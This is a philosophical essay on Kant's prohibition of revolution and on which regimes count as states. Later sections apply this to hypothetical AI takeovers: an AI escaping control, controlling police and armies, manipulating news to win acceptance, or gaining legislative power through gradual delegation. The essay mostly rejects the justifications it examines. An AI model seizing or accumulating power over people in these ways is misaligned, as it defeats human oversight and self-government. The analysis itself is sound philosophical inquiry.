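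Klein answers that Kant can treat unjust law as valid and still demand its reform. *The Iusnaturalist Legitimation of Positive Law in I. Kant* finds in the Doctrine of Right an "iusnaturalist" (natural-law) defence of positive law. That seems the best description of Kant's position. He has a moral reason for wanting positive law to bind people who think it unjust, and a positivist of Waldron's kind can accept that reason.

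The dispute has limited bearing on whether an unlawful beginning cancels the duty to obey. Alexy's threshold concerns how unjust a law is, not how the lawgiver came to power, and Capps and Rivers think that Kant's constitution is largely procedural and leaves little room for courts to review legislation for injustice. A critic of the positivist reading may have grounds to disobey a revolutionary government's monstrous decree, but has no general permission to disobey the government because it is revolutionary.

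### When has a revolution succeeded?

Kant makes the duty to obey the new regime depend on the revolution's success, but he gives no test of success. Success does not require the dethroned monarch to give up, since the duty holds even while he plots his return from abroad.

The appendix suggests that what matters is who has legislative power over the people living there. Kant's account of 1789 fits this, because it identifies the change of ruler by the transfer of that power rather than by the end of fighting. He says that when Louis XVI left the representatives of the people to deal with the public debt, legislative power over taxation and government passed to them, and the monarch's supreme power disappeared (6:341).

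Even so, the test is partly circular. A new government can legislate effectively only if enough judges, tax collectors and soldiers carry out its orders. Until it succeeds, they have a duty to refuse, but if enough of them fail in that duty, it succeeds and the rest acquire a duty to obey it. Kant's principle therefore guides people once the matter is settled, but gives no useful guidance to a tax collector who receives conflicting instructions from the old and new governments and whose choice will help decide which one prevails.

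Suppose neither side wins, and Bruno's uprising stalls at the stream. The rebels hold the north bank, where Bruno lives, and the old council holds the south bank, where Anna lives. Each side has a council, courts and tax collectors, and each claims the whole valley.

If Kant's rule is to obey whoever has power over you, then Bruno must obey the northern council and Anna the southern one. But whether the rising has succeeded depends on what it was meant to win. If the valley is still one people, the northern council is a rebel group that runs courts, and Bruno owes his taxes to the south. If the northerners are now a separate people, their revolution has succeeded, and a southern attempt to retake the bank is a war between states. Kant's criterion identifies the supreme power within a people, so it can't also settle whether the valley contains one people or two.

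Kant does rule out describing the valley as one state with two sovereigns. In the 1793 essay he says that one state cannot contain two persons exempt from coercion, because neither would be subject to coercive laws and so neither could wrong the other. In *Perpetual Peace* (8:346) he considers a state that has split into two parts, each claiming the whole, and calls this condition anarchy. But he says this to explain why a foreign power that helps one side is not interfering in another state's constitution. If he meant it as an answer for the inhabitants, neither Anna nor Bruno would owe obedience to the courts sitting on their own side of the stream.

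Anna might propose that the old council keeps everyone's allegiance until the rebels have won the entire valley. This fits Kant's view that subjects may not desert an existing government for its challengers. It would also mean that Bruno owes obedience to a council that can neither protect him nor hear his case. He would still owe it after twenty years of stalemate, since Kant sets no period after which such a claim lapses.

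The strip that Anna and Bruno first quarrelled over now lies on the north bank, because the flood moved the stream into her land. Under the old council's law the boundary did not move, so the strip is still Anna's. The northern council passes a law that boundaries follow the water, which makes the strip Bruno's. When Anna wades across to mow the hay, she is trespassing under the northern law but not under the old one, and no judge has authority over both councils.

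## Does every regime that wins power count as a state?

The two councils in the divided valley at least had laws and courts. Suppose an armed band drives both of them out. Its men take hay when their horses need it and beat anyone who complains. They have more power over Anna and Bruno than either council had, but they have given the valley no law. Kant says that subjects must obey the order that a successful revolution has set up, so Anna first has to know whether the band has set up any order. Kant gives no test for this in the Doctrine of Right. He comes closest in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), a book based on his university lectures.

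### Law, freedom and force

In the *Anthropology* (7:330–331), Kant calls freedom and law the two pivots of civil legislation and adds that they need force (*Gewalt*) to have any effect. He then combines the three in four ways.

| Condition | Law | Freedom | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Despotism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Barbarism | No | No | Yes |
| Republic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

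The band's rule is barbarism. If its leader published a code that favoured his friends, and judges applied it, the valley would be a despotism. The valley was close to anarchy before it had a council, when Anna and Bruno agreed on principles that nobody could enforce.

The Kant Lexicon's entry *Despotism* finds this scheme in Kant's lectures as early as 1777–78, so he already had it when he wrote the ban on revolution. The entry suggests that Kant's other two kinds of despotism, paternal government and the union of legislative and executive power, are varieties of law and force without freedom. Freedom here means living only under laws to which one could have consented. A despotism therefore has a legal order, but its laws fail the test of the original contract.

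Kant also says that only a republic deserves to be called a true civil constitution. If he meant that only a republic is a state, then nobody would owe a despot obedience. B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka, who wrote a commentary on the Doctrine of Right, come close to this view: according to Smajević Roljić in *Conversations with Kant*, they hold that people may rebel against any government that is not republican. But Kant calls paternal government the greatest despotism conceivable in the same essay where he forbids all resistance. By his definitions most of the monarchies of his day were despotisms, but he still counted them as states, though defective ones, and wanted their subjects to obey while their rulers reformed them.

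Varden disagrees in *Kant's Four Political Conditions*. She thinks that people may have prudential reasons to obey a despot but no moral obligation to do so, because his laws do not rest on principles of freedom. She also translates *Gewalt* as "violence", partly because Kant glosses it with the Latin *violentia* (6:307). Her view may well be more attractive than Kant's, but it is hard to reconcile with his demand that people obey very defective governments.

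If despotisms are states, the important distinction is between despotism and barbarism. A despot's subjects may complain, but they commit a crime if they take up arms. Under barbarism there is no sovereign to rebel against, so people are back in the state of nature and may force one another into a civil condition. Wonicki (2023), in *Kant and Revolution*, therefore doubts that armed resistance to barbarism is revolution at all. Grgić (2023), in the Croatian doctoral thesis *Barbari, despoti i sloboda govora* (Barbarians, Despots and Free Speech), likewise holds that people may resist a barbaric regime but can have no *right* to rebel against it, since for Kant rights presuppose a state.

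### The strict reading and the virtuous rebel

Strict readers of Kant think he left no room for such exceptions. He writes that a people must endure "even what is held to be an unbearable abuse of supreme authority" (6:320). The words "is held to be" refer to what the people call unbearable, whether or not they are right.

Mallard (2011), in *Freedom Under the Law*, grounds this reading in Kant's idea of freedom. Mallard argues that external freedom in Kant's sense is formal, meaning that it consists in everyone's choices being subject to universal law, whatever people are then able to do. So a citizen who obeys an unjust law does not give up the freedom that the state exists to secure, because being bound by common law is part of that freedom. Many liberals instead think of political freedom as a set of protected liberties, which a bad government can take away.

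This is a good answer to someone who wants to revolt over an unfair tax. It helps the strict reader less when rulers govern without a common law or put some of their subjects outside it, because those subjects lack external freedom even in Mallard's formal sense.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepts the ban on revolution as a matter of Right but thinks that a good person may sometimes break it. In *Taking the Law into Our Own Hands*, Korsgaard (2008) argues that a just revolution would have to accord with the general will, and that the government speaks for the general will. A government's imperfection can't justify revolution, because then revolution would always be justified. But justice is also a virtue, and a person with that virtue obeys the law because she cares about human rights. If the government turns its courts and police against those rights, her obedience helps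 to violate them. Korsgaard calls this perverted justice. She thinks the just person may then find that she can protect human rights only by taking the law into her own hands.

Korsgaard compares the rebel to someone who stops another person's suicide, overriding his choice to preserve his capacity to choose. The comparison is not very convincing, because the rescuer interferes with one person who is in danger, while a rebel changes the government of millions, many of whom may not want to be rescued.

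Mallard's main objection is about motive. For Kant, a person fulfils a duty of Right virtuously when she does it because it is her duty. Korsgaard's just person instead obeys because the law serves human rights, and only that reason disappears when the law stops serving them. Mallard adds that if the ethical duty to obey did rest on the government's protection of rights, it would be absent under a government that violated them, and so could not turn against itself, as Korsgaard claims it does.

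In *Sidestepping morality*, Flikschuh (2008) objects that Korsgaard blurs the distinction between a regime that is legitimate but unjust and one that is legitimate and just. Citizens need that distinction to reform an unjust regime without first denying its authority. Flikschuh also denies that a rebel can speak for the people, because without a state there are only many private wills, and these will not all favour the same rebel.

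Flikschuh's criticism is sound, but both she and Korsgaard are discussing governments that have authority. If a regime has none, a subject who resists it need not choose between Right and virtue, because she has no duty to the regime.

### Tyrannies that are not states

Maliks and the Canadian legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein hold that some tyrannies are not states. On their view, Kant's ban on resistance can remain absolute within a state, because people must obey a state only because it lets them live under public law. The subjects of a regime that rules by force alone are still in the state of nature. They have a duty to leave it, and resisting the regime may be the only way to do so.

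Kant's wording permits the second reading. When he forbids resistance to a tyrant, he calls the tyrant the head of state and describes the tyrant's power as legislative, so he assumes that a state with a legislator exists. But he never says that the ban lapses under barbarism, and he says very little about barbarism. Grgić, who defends this reading, concedes that the concept of barbarism must be worked out further before anyone can use it to tell legitimate regimes from illegitimate ones. The reading is therefore best understood as an extension of Kant's theory.

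Kenneth Westphal, another Kant scholar, makes the duty conditional in a different way. He finds two grounds of obligation in Kant. The first, Kant's principles of law, requires obedience only to legitimate law. The second, which is Kant's reason for obeying actual, imperfect states, is that membership in a state helps people control their immoral inclinations and improve their characters. On this account, Kant made the duty sound unconditional because he thought existing states easily met the condition. Unlike Maliks's test for what counts as a state, Westphal's second ground depends on how a regime affects the people living under it. A regime with orderly courts that trained its subjects to inform on their neighbours might pass Maliks's test more easily than Westphal's.

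### Conditions for being a state

Varden (2025), in *Kant on Political Obligations*, reports that interpreters in what she calls the liberal republican camp, to which Ripstein belongs, tend to agree that a regime must meet some minimum before anyone has political obligations to it. They disagree about the minimum. None of them gives exactly the following list, but one can assemble it from what they say:

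1. The regime rules through general laws that it makes public, and its officials mostly keep to them.
2. Courts or similar bodies settle disputes under those laws.
3. People's bodies and possessions are secure most of the time.
4. The law treats every subject as someone who has rights.

The first two conditions come directly from Kant's idea of a civil condition. The third comes from Ripstein. *Ripstein, Kant and barbarism* (2010), a Crooked Timber blog post about his work, explains that he thinks even an oppressive despotism protects persons and property most of the time and lets people petition the sovereign. Under barbarism, by contrast, gangsters use the machinery of the state to exercise arbitrary power. Under the fourth condition, a regime that protects most people but preys on the rest does not qualify as a state. Varden's *Kant and Arendt on Barbaric and Totalitarian Evil* adapts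 a phrase from the political theorist Hannah Arendt to say that barbarism violently denies people "the right to have rights". None of the conditions depends on how a regime came to power, so they could also apply to a regime set up by an AI.

A regime can meet these conditions without being a democracy, even if many of its laws are unjust. Kant's own unequal state, in which women and servants had no vote, could pass because he thought the law still protected them. A slave society fails the fourth condition because its law treats some human beings as property. That would exclude many historical governments, including some that people now regard as early republics.

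Interpreters disagree most clearly about free speech. Smajević Roljić thinks Kant would have allowed rebellion where the government forbids public criticism and makes immoral demands, because people could no longer work for reform. Grgić replies that a regime's legitimacy does not depend on free speech. Grgić has the better reading of Kant. Prussian censors obstructed Kant's own work in 1792, and he never suggested that Prussia had ceased to be a state. Still, a regime that silences everyone has removed the one remedy he thought subjects should always have, so censorship is at least a reason to examine the other conditions more closely.

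Kantians also disagree about who has to suffer before a regime counts as barbaric. Grgić distinguishes discriminatory from non-discriminatory barbarism and thinks that other Kantians have neglected the second kind. The distinction matters because a regime could treat everyone equally and still destroy the rule of law, as the band in the valley would if it robbed Anna and Bruno alike.

Varden doubts that the question has a yes-or-no answer. She treats Kant's four conditions as ideas that no society realises perfectly, and thinks every actual society mixes them. Her example is a country where women may not own property and the law does not protect wives against rape by their husbands. It may have an excellent law of contract for men, but it is far from clear why these women should owe it the same obedience. Wonicki similarly thinks that pure barbarism hardly ever occurs in practice, since any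 ruler needs at least some legal elements to keep order.

### Nazi Germany as a test

Ripstein considers Nazi Germany the clearest case of a regime that was not a state. Smajević Roljić quotes him on violations of human rights "so fundamental that they undermine the organization that commits them". This case is harder than that of the armed band because Germany had laws, judges and civil servants.

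Two hypothetical grocers had shops in Munich in 1938. One was neither Jewish nor politically active. If his landlord broke the lease, he could sue and would probably get a fair judgement. The other was Jewish. She had lost her citizenship under a law of 1935, and in November 1938 the government published a decree that forced her to close her shop by the end of the year. In 1943 another decree transferred the punishment of Jews from the courts to the police.

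The law protected even the first grocer less than he thought, although the regime seems to meet the first three conditions in his case. In July 1934 the government retroactively declared a series of political murders by its own men lawful, and the secret police could lock people up without court review. In 1939 Hitler signed a secret note authorising the killing of disabled patients. The law therefore did not reliably bind officials. Yet the persecution of the second grocer was largely public and orderly, so someone who looked only for published laws and working courts might classify the regime as a despotism.

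The fourth condition gives a different result. Kant thinks a law differs from one person imposing their will on another because all decide the same thing for each. The Nazi government excluded Jews from the "all", so its decrees were the will of one group backed by force, and the second grocer had no more duty to obey them than to obey a robber. Ripstein's conclusion follows if we add that an organisation that rules this way cannot represent the united will for anybody, including the first grocer.

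Someone who follows Varden might resist that last step and say that the regime was barbaric towards Jews but still gave other Germans something like a legal order. That would explain why the first grocer still seems to owe his rent while the government is murdering his neighbours. But Kant's theory can explain why he owes it without treating the government as sovereign. People have provisional rights even in the state of nature, so a lease can bind him there too.

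Varden's approach gives less guidance to the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, because they could not overthrow only the barbaric part of the government. On the second reading, they were resisting a power that had no claim to obedience. On the strict reading, a German was right to refuse to take part in the killings, under Kant's exception for inner morality, but the officers were traitors. That is a strong reason to prefer the second reading as a theory of political obligation, though it doesn't prove that Kant held it.

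### Who decides whether a power is a state?

The second reading seems to let subjects judge their sovereign, which Kant wanted to rule out. Suppose Anna may resist once she concludes that the valley's rulers are barbarians. A rebel who would have called the king a tyrant will instead say that he isn't a king, and nobody has authority to settle the dispute.

In *Kant, the State, and Revolution*, Maliks answers that people's main responsibility is to judge the moral standing of the whole polity rather than the morality of each law. Anna must ask whether the people collecting a tax are a public authority. If she finds that they are, she has to accept their judgement about the tax and may not refuse to pay because she thinks it unjust. Maliks argues that this is compatible with Kantian authority.

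He is right that somebody has to make the first judgement, and a theory of obedience cannot rule out every private judgement about whom to obey. If a man in a robe tells Anna that he is a judge, she can't settle the matter by deferring to him. Strict readers also need her to judge, because they tell her to obey whoever holds supreme authority, and after a revolution she has to work out who that is.

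But the strict reader can still object that Maliks asks her to judge a moral question. She can see whether courts are sitting, but neighbours may disagree about whether a regime respects people enough to count as a state, as sincerely as Anna and Bruno disagreed about the stream. Maliks calls for a morally demanding definition of the state, and a more demanding definition leads to more of the disputes that public law is supposed to end. A less demanding definition avoids many of these disputes, but under it the Jewish grocer may be obliged to obey the people who are robbing her.

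The best compromise is to keep the moral condition narrow. Anna should ask whether the rulers leave any group without legal standing, so that officials may take its members' property or lives and no court will hear them. This is a moral test, but she can often apply it by reading the laws and seeing whom the courts turn away. A German who read the 1943 decree could see what it did without a subtle theory of justice. If Anna merely thinks that the courts decide too many cases for the rich, she has found injustice within a state and must work for reform.

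Honest people will still disagree about some regimes. Kant would probably tell Anna to obey when in doubt, because if she resists and is mistaken, she helps to destroy the public law that everyone needs. That advice is easier to accept for people the regime leaves alone than for those it persecutes, who may not survive until the doubt is resolved. Being right about the band also doesn't give Anna authority over Bruno. She may help to drive the band out and compel Bruno to accept a common court, but she may not make herself the court's only judge.

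## Would an AI takeover be a revolution, a conquest or a handover?

Kant's statement that subjects must obey a new regime (6:322–323) is about revolution, in which the subjects of a state overthrow its constitution. An AI takeover might be a conquest or a handover instead. Kant has different rules for each, so the duty to obey would then need some other support in his texts. An armed band that controls a valley, for example, could have taken power in any of these ways. If its men were farmers from the valley, they rebelled against their own government. If they came from outside, they conquered it. If the valley's council hired them to collect taxes, later let them set the taxes, and eventually found that nobody took its orders any more, the council gradually handed over power.

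### Tool, subject or outsider

How we classify an AI takeover depends largely on whether the AI was somebody's tool, a subject of the state, or an outsider before it took power. Kant did not apply these categories to machines, so using them here extends his theory.

If a general seizes the capital with AI systems that follow his orders, the systems are tools and the general is the revolutionary. The rules for revolution apply to him as they would if he had used cannon, and the new regime is his. If the systems escape his control and the government collapses, but they are still only tools, then nobody is in charge. Tools can bring down a government, as a burst dam might, but they can't found a constitution. So anyone who holds that an AI can only ever be a tool should also hold that a takeover by an AI creates no new regime to obey.

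A subject is someone on whom the law can impose duties, so an AI could be one only if it were a person in Kant's sense. Subjects need not have political power. In *Philosophy of Law*, Kant calls servants and others without a vote passive citizens (6:314–315). If an AI that worked for a ministry were in a similar position, its seizure of power would be a servants' revolt, to which 6:322–323 applies directly. But Kant also says that the laws must respect passive citizens' natural freedom and equality, and must let them work their way up to full citizenship. A state that owns an AI and may delete it whenever it likes has never treated it as a subject, so the state can't call it a rebellious subject once the AI takes power.

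An AI that was a person but belonged to no state would be in a state of nature with everyone else. Kant has two sets of rules for such outsiders. The right of nations, which governs war and peace between states, lets a state attack a neighbour whose growing power threatens it (6:346) but forbids the winner to subjugate the loser. Cosmopolitan right, which governs dealings with foreigners, lets them visit a country and offer to trade, but they may settle there only by agreement. An AI fits the right of nations imperfectly, because it may have neither a people nor a territory. But under either set of rules, an outsider that seized supreme power would be a conqueror.

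A takeover by an AI acting on its own account is probably best classified as a conquest. By then the AI is no longer anybody's tool, and AI systems today are property, not subjects. So if an AI can be a person at all, Kant's rules on conquest fit its takeover better than his rules on revolution.

### What a conqueror may do

Kant says that no war between independent states may aim at punishment, extermination or subjugation (6:347). Punishment requires a superior, and states have none. Subjugation would end a state's moral existence, either by merging its people with the victor's or by enslaving them. A state may fight to keep what belongs to it, but not to gain power that would threaten others.

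In Kant's account, the victor sets the terms of peace on the strength of his power, not because he was in the right. He may not make the defeated state pay for the war, since that would amount to punishing it. The conquered state and its subjects keep their civil freedom (Hastie translates this as "political liberty"), so the victor may not make the country a colony or its people slaves (6:348). A colony, for Kant, is a people with its own constitution, legislature and land but under the supreme executive power of another state, as Ireland was under Great Britain in his day.

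An AI that left every parliament in session but took control of the police and the armed forces would make human beings a colony in this sense. Kant's rule forbids this too, even though many people might prefer it to direct rule by an AI.

Kant also considers an unjust enemy, a state whose declared principles would make peace impossible if every state adopted them. Other states may unite to take away its power to do wrong. They may not divide up its territory, because its people can't lose their original right to form a commonwealth. The people may, however, end up with a new constitution that makes war less likely (6:349). If an AI argued that human beings are an unjust enemy because they break treaties and build nuclear weapons, and it were right, this rule would allow it to disarm them but wouldn't give it a right to govern them.

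### What the conquered owe

Kant says explicitly that people must obey a regime founded by revolution, but he doesn't say explicitly whether a conquered people must obey their conqueror, so readers have to piece his view together.

Kant's general rule that everyone must obey the existing legislative power, whatever its origin (6:319), seems to cover conquerors. Loriaux notes in *Kant on Unjust Taking of Territory and State Legitimacy* that Kant knew conquest and forced annexation had produced most existing states, and apparently did not think this made them illegitimate. Miller gives the reason in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*. For Kant, people must support a legitimate state because they cannot avoid dealing with one another, so it does not matter how its borders came about. The argument from judgement also applies, since a conqueror's subjects have no more authority to judge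 his right to rule than a usurper's subjects have.

In *Perpetual Peace*, however, Kant calls a state "a trunk with its own roots" (8:344). He says that grafting it onto another state destroys it as a moral person and contradicts the original contract that any right over a people presupposes. He is discussing rulers who acquire states by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, but Miller thinks the point also covers annexation, even if the annexing state makes everyone a citizen. After the revolution in France, there was still a French people for the new government to represent. If a neighbour had annexed France, there would have been no such people, and the new ruler would seem to have no right to rule.

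It is unclear how far this point applies, because Kant does not explain what makes individuals a people, apart from the state they share. Miller argues that Kant tacitly relied on national character. On Miller's view, Kantians can explain what is wrong with a well-governed annexation only by appealing to nationality or to what the annexed people actually want.

An AI conqueror might have no people of its own to merge with the people it conquered. If it took over France and governed it as France, the French would remain a people with their own state, and the takeover would resemble a usurpation more than an annexation. Kant's remark about roots is a weaker objection to that AI than to one that merged all countries into a single state.

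The duty to obey probably extends to some conquests. If a conqueror gives the conquered people common public laws and leaves them their civil freedom, 6:319 appears to require each of them to obey. They owe him nothing if he enslaves them, since Kant denies that conquest can make anyone a slave. In a colony, which has a foreign executive but its own legislature, the legislature is sovereign by Kant's definition. These conclusions are inferred from a general rule and from limits on the victor, so they have less support in the texts than the duty to obey a revolutionary regime, which Kant states outright.

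A takeover by a well-behaved AI would resemble what Taylor, in *Territorial Jurisdiction*, calls an "ideal takeover", in which a state takes control of another's territory without violence and then governs it justly. Critics use this case against functionalism, the view that a state's right to its territory rests only on how well it governs. They say functionalism would give the usurper a right to the territory. Taylor replies that a state loses its rights against interference in proportion to the injustice it commits. It might lose its protection against economic sanctions but not against occupation. On this view, an AI could not justify replacing a government by pointing to ordinary injustices, even if it would govern better.

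Li (2024), in *Justifying the State, Individual Uptake, and Territorial Annexation*, makes a similar complaint, mainly against Kantians. Li argues that their way of justifying the state lets an annexer "whitewash" its seizure by governing well afterwards. Li would also require that the annexed population accept the new rule, though an AI that controlled the news could probably produce that acceptance. Kant could not agree to this requirement, because he thinks people have a duty to live under a state whether or not they accept it. The complaint is only partly true of Kant, who lets the usurper keep what he took but never calls the seizure right.

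### Founding a state by force

An AI might offer the more ambitious excuse that only force could establish law where there was none. Defenders of European colonisation had made much the same argument, which Kant rejected (6:353). He allowed people to settle in a newly discovered country without the inhabitants' consent only if they stayed far enough away not to interfere with anyone's use of the land. Where the inhabitants were herders or hunters, who need large areas, settlers could take land only by contract, and the contract could not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant had accepted the colonial practices of his time before changing his mind.

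Defenders of colonisation claimed that it civilised barbarous peoples, or that it rid the home country of criminals who might reform in a place like New Holland (now Australia). Kant replies that good purposes cannot remove the injustice of the means. He then considers a better objection, that the whole earth would still be lawless if everyone had been so scrupulous about founding states by force. He answers that revolutionaries make the same sort of excuse when they say that the people may use force to reform a corrupt constitution, because colonisers and revolutionaries both want to be unjust once so that justice can flourish afterwards.

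Yet Kant says that people in a state of nature may force one another into a civil condition (6:312), and a coloniser could claim to be doing that. The two passages are consistent if the right to compel has limits. It holds only between people who can't avoid one another, like Anna and Bruno, and settlers who sail to another continent could have stayed at home. Anna may also force Bruno only to accept a court that binds her too, whereas the settlers made themselves the judges of who owned the land they wanted.

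An AI could not so easily stay at home. If it were a person living among humans in a state of nature, each side could compel the other to accept common laws, but that would not entitle the AI to make the laws alone. It also could not claim to bring law to lawless people, since most humans already live in states.

Kant thinks that states are in a state of nature with one another and have a duty to leave it, so an AI might present its world government as the civil condition they have failed to create. Kant doubted that a union covering such vast regions could govern them or protect its members (6:350), but that objection might not hold against an AI that could police the whole planet. He also wanted states to form a voluntary congress that they could dissolve at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that another passage (6:344) implies that states may compel one another to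 join a union. Even so, the members of that union would be states under a common law, so an AI that abolished the states would not be creating such a union.

Prosperity would not justify the AI's rule either. Kant describes how "a mere Jurist" might defend a sovereign's right to send his subjects to war. The jurist would argue that without the state there would be far fewer cattle, potatoes and people, so the sovereign may use his subjects as his own products. Kant accepts this reasoning for animals but rejects it for human beings, who are ends in themselves and share in making the laws (6:344–346). An AI whose medicine and farming let billions more people live would have no more right than the sovereign to treat them as its products.

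### How Louis XVI lost his sovereignty

Power can also change hands without an attack, and Kant thought this had happened in France in 1789. Maliks contrasts the commoners' deputies of that year, who deliberated in a forum that had a legal foundation, with the crowd that stormed the royal palace in August 1792. On his reading, Kant saw the events of 1789 as a legitimate reform and those of 1792 as a rebellion.

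The French crown was deep in debt, and Louis XVI had summoned the Estates General, an old assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners. Kant's account of what followed (6:341), filled out with a point that Maliks finds in his notes, yields this argument:

1. The king left the people's representatives to take on the public debt, which they had to guarantee with the people's property.
2. Only someone with supreme authority over property can do that, and this authority belongs to the sovereign.
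3. Whoever is responsible for the debts must also be able to stop the government from running up new ones through extravagance or war.
4. So legislative power over the government, as well as over taxes, passed to the representatives, whatever the king intended.

The history fits Kant's account badly. Maliks points out that the king convened the three estates, not the people as a whole, and that his letter of April 1789 asked only for advice and assistance. He suggests that Kant may have been thinking of the royal session of 23 June. Louis promised there not to borrow without the Estates' consent but kept a veto over their decisions, and so tried to divide a sovereignty that Kant thought indivisible. But the commoners had already declared themselves the National Assembly on 17 June, so the session can't have authorised that declaration. Even if Kant misdescribed the facts, he could still be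 right that a ruler can lose supreme power by giving away part of it, without meaning to and without anyone rebelling.

Kant also denies that the assembly had tacitly promised to return the king's power once it had dealt with the debt. He argues that such a contract would be void because supreme legislative authority is inalienable, "the most personal of all Rights". Whoever holds it can make decisions for the people through their collective will, but cannot sign away that will, which is the basis of all public contracts (6:342).

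On Kant's account, nobody can alienate legislative authority, but Louis could lose it because it had never been his own. It belongs originally to the people. In an unpublished note that Maliks quotes, Kant says that the king's legislative power rested only on his representing the whole people, and that once their deputies had assembled, "he was nothing". Authority therefore returned to the people in 1789, whereas a people that handed its authority to an AI would be giving it away.

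### Delegating the budget, then the law

Suppose a parliament decides that an AI can manage public money better than its members can. At first the AI drafts a budget and parliament votes on it. Parliament gives up no power by doing this, just as Louis would have given up none by listening to advice. Next, parliament decides that the AI's budget will take effect unless a majority rejects it within thirty days. Even if parliament rarely uses this veto, it still makes the final decision, and in Kant's terms the AI is at most an official acting under the sovereign's laws.

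Suppose parliament then gives up the vote, and the AI sets taxes and spending itself. Kant's argument about Louis now applies. An AI responsible for balancing the budget needs control over whatever might unbalance it, including pensions, hospitals and wars. If it can refuse to fund any law, it can decide which laws have any effect. Kant reserves at least one decision for the citizens, who must consent through their representatives to each declaration of war, not just to war in general (6:345–346). Parliament therefore may not leave that decision to an AI.

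Finally, parliament passes an act that lets the AI make laws directly. Parliament can still legally repeal the act, but by now the ministries, banks and police run on the AI's instructions, and they continue to do so after a new majority votes for repeal. Nobody has rebelled. If the existing legislative power is the one whose laws officials carry out, it passed to the AI before that vote, at some point nobody could identify.

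Kant holds that supreme legislative authority is inalienable, which implies that parliament had no right to give it up. Parliament could delegate tasks, but it could not bind the people never to take them back, so the AI cannot cite the act as the source of a right to rule. Kant also denies that a sovereign may change the form of the state as it pleases (6:340). One of his examples is an aristocracy whose members agree to submit to an autocrat, which is close to what this parliament did.

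Kant let an unelected king represent the people, which might suggest that a people should be able to choose an AI to do the same. An AI may be unable to represent anybody, but even if it could, a representative does not own the authority it exercises. Louis XVI lost his authority once the people's deputies had assembled, so an AI that ignored the vote for repeal would be claiming more than Kant allowed a king.

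A handover can therefore put an AI in power without valid authorisation, even if parliament voted for every step. Its regime is then the result of an AI takeover.

The deputies who voted for repeal have a better claim than Louis had, because their power never rightfully passed to the AI, while his already belonged to the people by the time he wanted it back. But if the AI is now the existing legislative power, the invalid handover doesn't release its subjects from obedience, just as a rebellion wouldn't have.

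## Could an AI be a sovereign in Kant's sense?

Kant's duty to obey the existing legislative power applies only if somebody is legislating. Power over people does not create this duty by itself, since nobody owes obedience to a flood that determines where everyone in a valley can live. The duty covers an AI only if the AI can place human beings under an obligation, and Kant thinks only a person can do that.

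### Persons and things

Kant defines a person as a subject to whom we can impute actions (6:223). To impute an action to someone is to treat them as its author, which requires that they acted freely and already knew the law that applied to them. A thing is anything to which we can't impute actions. If a dog kills a lamb, we may hold the dog's owner responsible, but not the dog.

The freedom in this definition is the freedom of a rational being under moral laws. Kant distinguishes this freedom from the ability to be conscious of oneself as the same being at different times. So neither intelligence nor consciousness would be enough to make an AI a person. The AI would have to be able to follow a law because it recognised the law as binding, even when it had a strong incentive to do something else.

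Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, argues that machines lack autonomy in Kant's sense because they can't choose which of their incentives to act on. Engineers call a system autonomous when it learns for itself how to act in a wide range of situations, but such a system still follows whichever incentive best satisfies the performance measures its designers gave it. Its designers can program it to do what is right, but not to choose freely to do it because it is right. Kumar, in *Kantian Agency and the AI Question*, similarly treats an AI as a thing unless it shows the ability to choose freely.

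Wright may be correct, but moves quickly from how a system works to what it cannot do. Kant says in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that human actions, as they appear in experience, follow universal laws just as other natural events do. He still thinks people are free, because they know their freedom through the moral law, not by observing themselves. An engineer who traced an AI's every decision to its training would not have shown that the AI was a thing, any more than a neuroscientist could show this about Anna. Good behaviour would not prove that the AI was a person either, since a thing might imitate it. Kant's definition specifies what an AI would have to be, but gives no way to find out whether a particular AI meets it.

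### Four kinds of being

Kant also classifies beings by whether they have rights and duties, and asks which of them can have relations of Right with human beings (6:241). The last column of the table applies his answers to AI.

| Kind of being | Kant's example | Does the relation exist? | Could such an AI oblige humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rights nor duties | Beings without reason | No | No |
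| Both rights and duties | Human beings | Yes | Yes, on equal terms |
| Duties but no rights | Slaves or bondsmen | No | No |
| Rights but no duties | God | Not for philosophy alone | No AI could be of this kind |

An AI with neither rights nor duties is a thing. It can frighten people into obeying it, but neither can put the other under an obligation.

Kant thinks there are no beings with duties but no rights, because they would be human beings without personality. Only a person can have duties, and a person also has rights. On his view, then, an AI could not have the status many people would like it to have, in which it had to obey the law but could make no claims of its own.

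Wright argues in *Rightful Machines* (2022) that designers should build machines to meet duties of Right before ethical ones. A driverless car that stops at a red light has done everything Right requires, whatever happens inside it. But in Kant's terms the car is still a thing, because it conforms to a duty without having one.

Wright's machines also follow the law rather than make it. If a vehicle's brakes fail and it must hit either one person or five, Wright thinks two duties of Right conflict, and a legislature or court has to decide which prevails. Different jurisdictions may decide differently, as long as they respect everyone's equal freedom. Wright warns that machines that acted on popular ethical preferences instead might manage people's lives paternalistically. Wright is writing about how to design machines and does not discuss a machine that has taken power.

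Kant's example of a being with rights but no duties is God. He leaves this category empty because God is not an object of possible experience. An AI would be such an object, so it could not belong in this category, however powerful it was. A human sovereign does not belong in it either. Kant says that a sovereign has rights against his subjects but no duties that they may enforce (6:319), but the sovereign still has duties, such as the duty to reform a bad constitution. If an AI were a person, it would have duties too, even if nobody could punish it for neglecting them.

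The remaining case is an AI with both rights and duties. Kant describes this as the relation of human beings to human beings, but his definition of a person does not mention humanity, so he probably knew of no other examples. Such an AI could oblige humans in the ways that they oblige one another. If Anna agreed to buy hay from it, she would owe it the price. But it could not bind her to more than she could bind it to in return, because innate freedom includes this equality. Human beings could also hold it to the law. Wright suggests that a coercive control system might not violate the rights even of a truly autonomous machine, because others may rightfully enforce duties of Right. The AI would therefore need something more than personhood to be Anna's sovereign, since personhood would only make it her equal.

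(Kumar considers whether an AI might instead be what Kant calls a person akin to a thing. Kant used this category for members of a household, over whom its head had special rights, so it would place an AI under human authority.)

### Ruling through a machine

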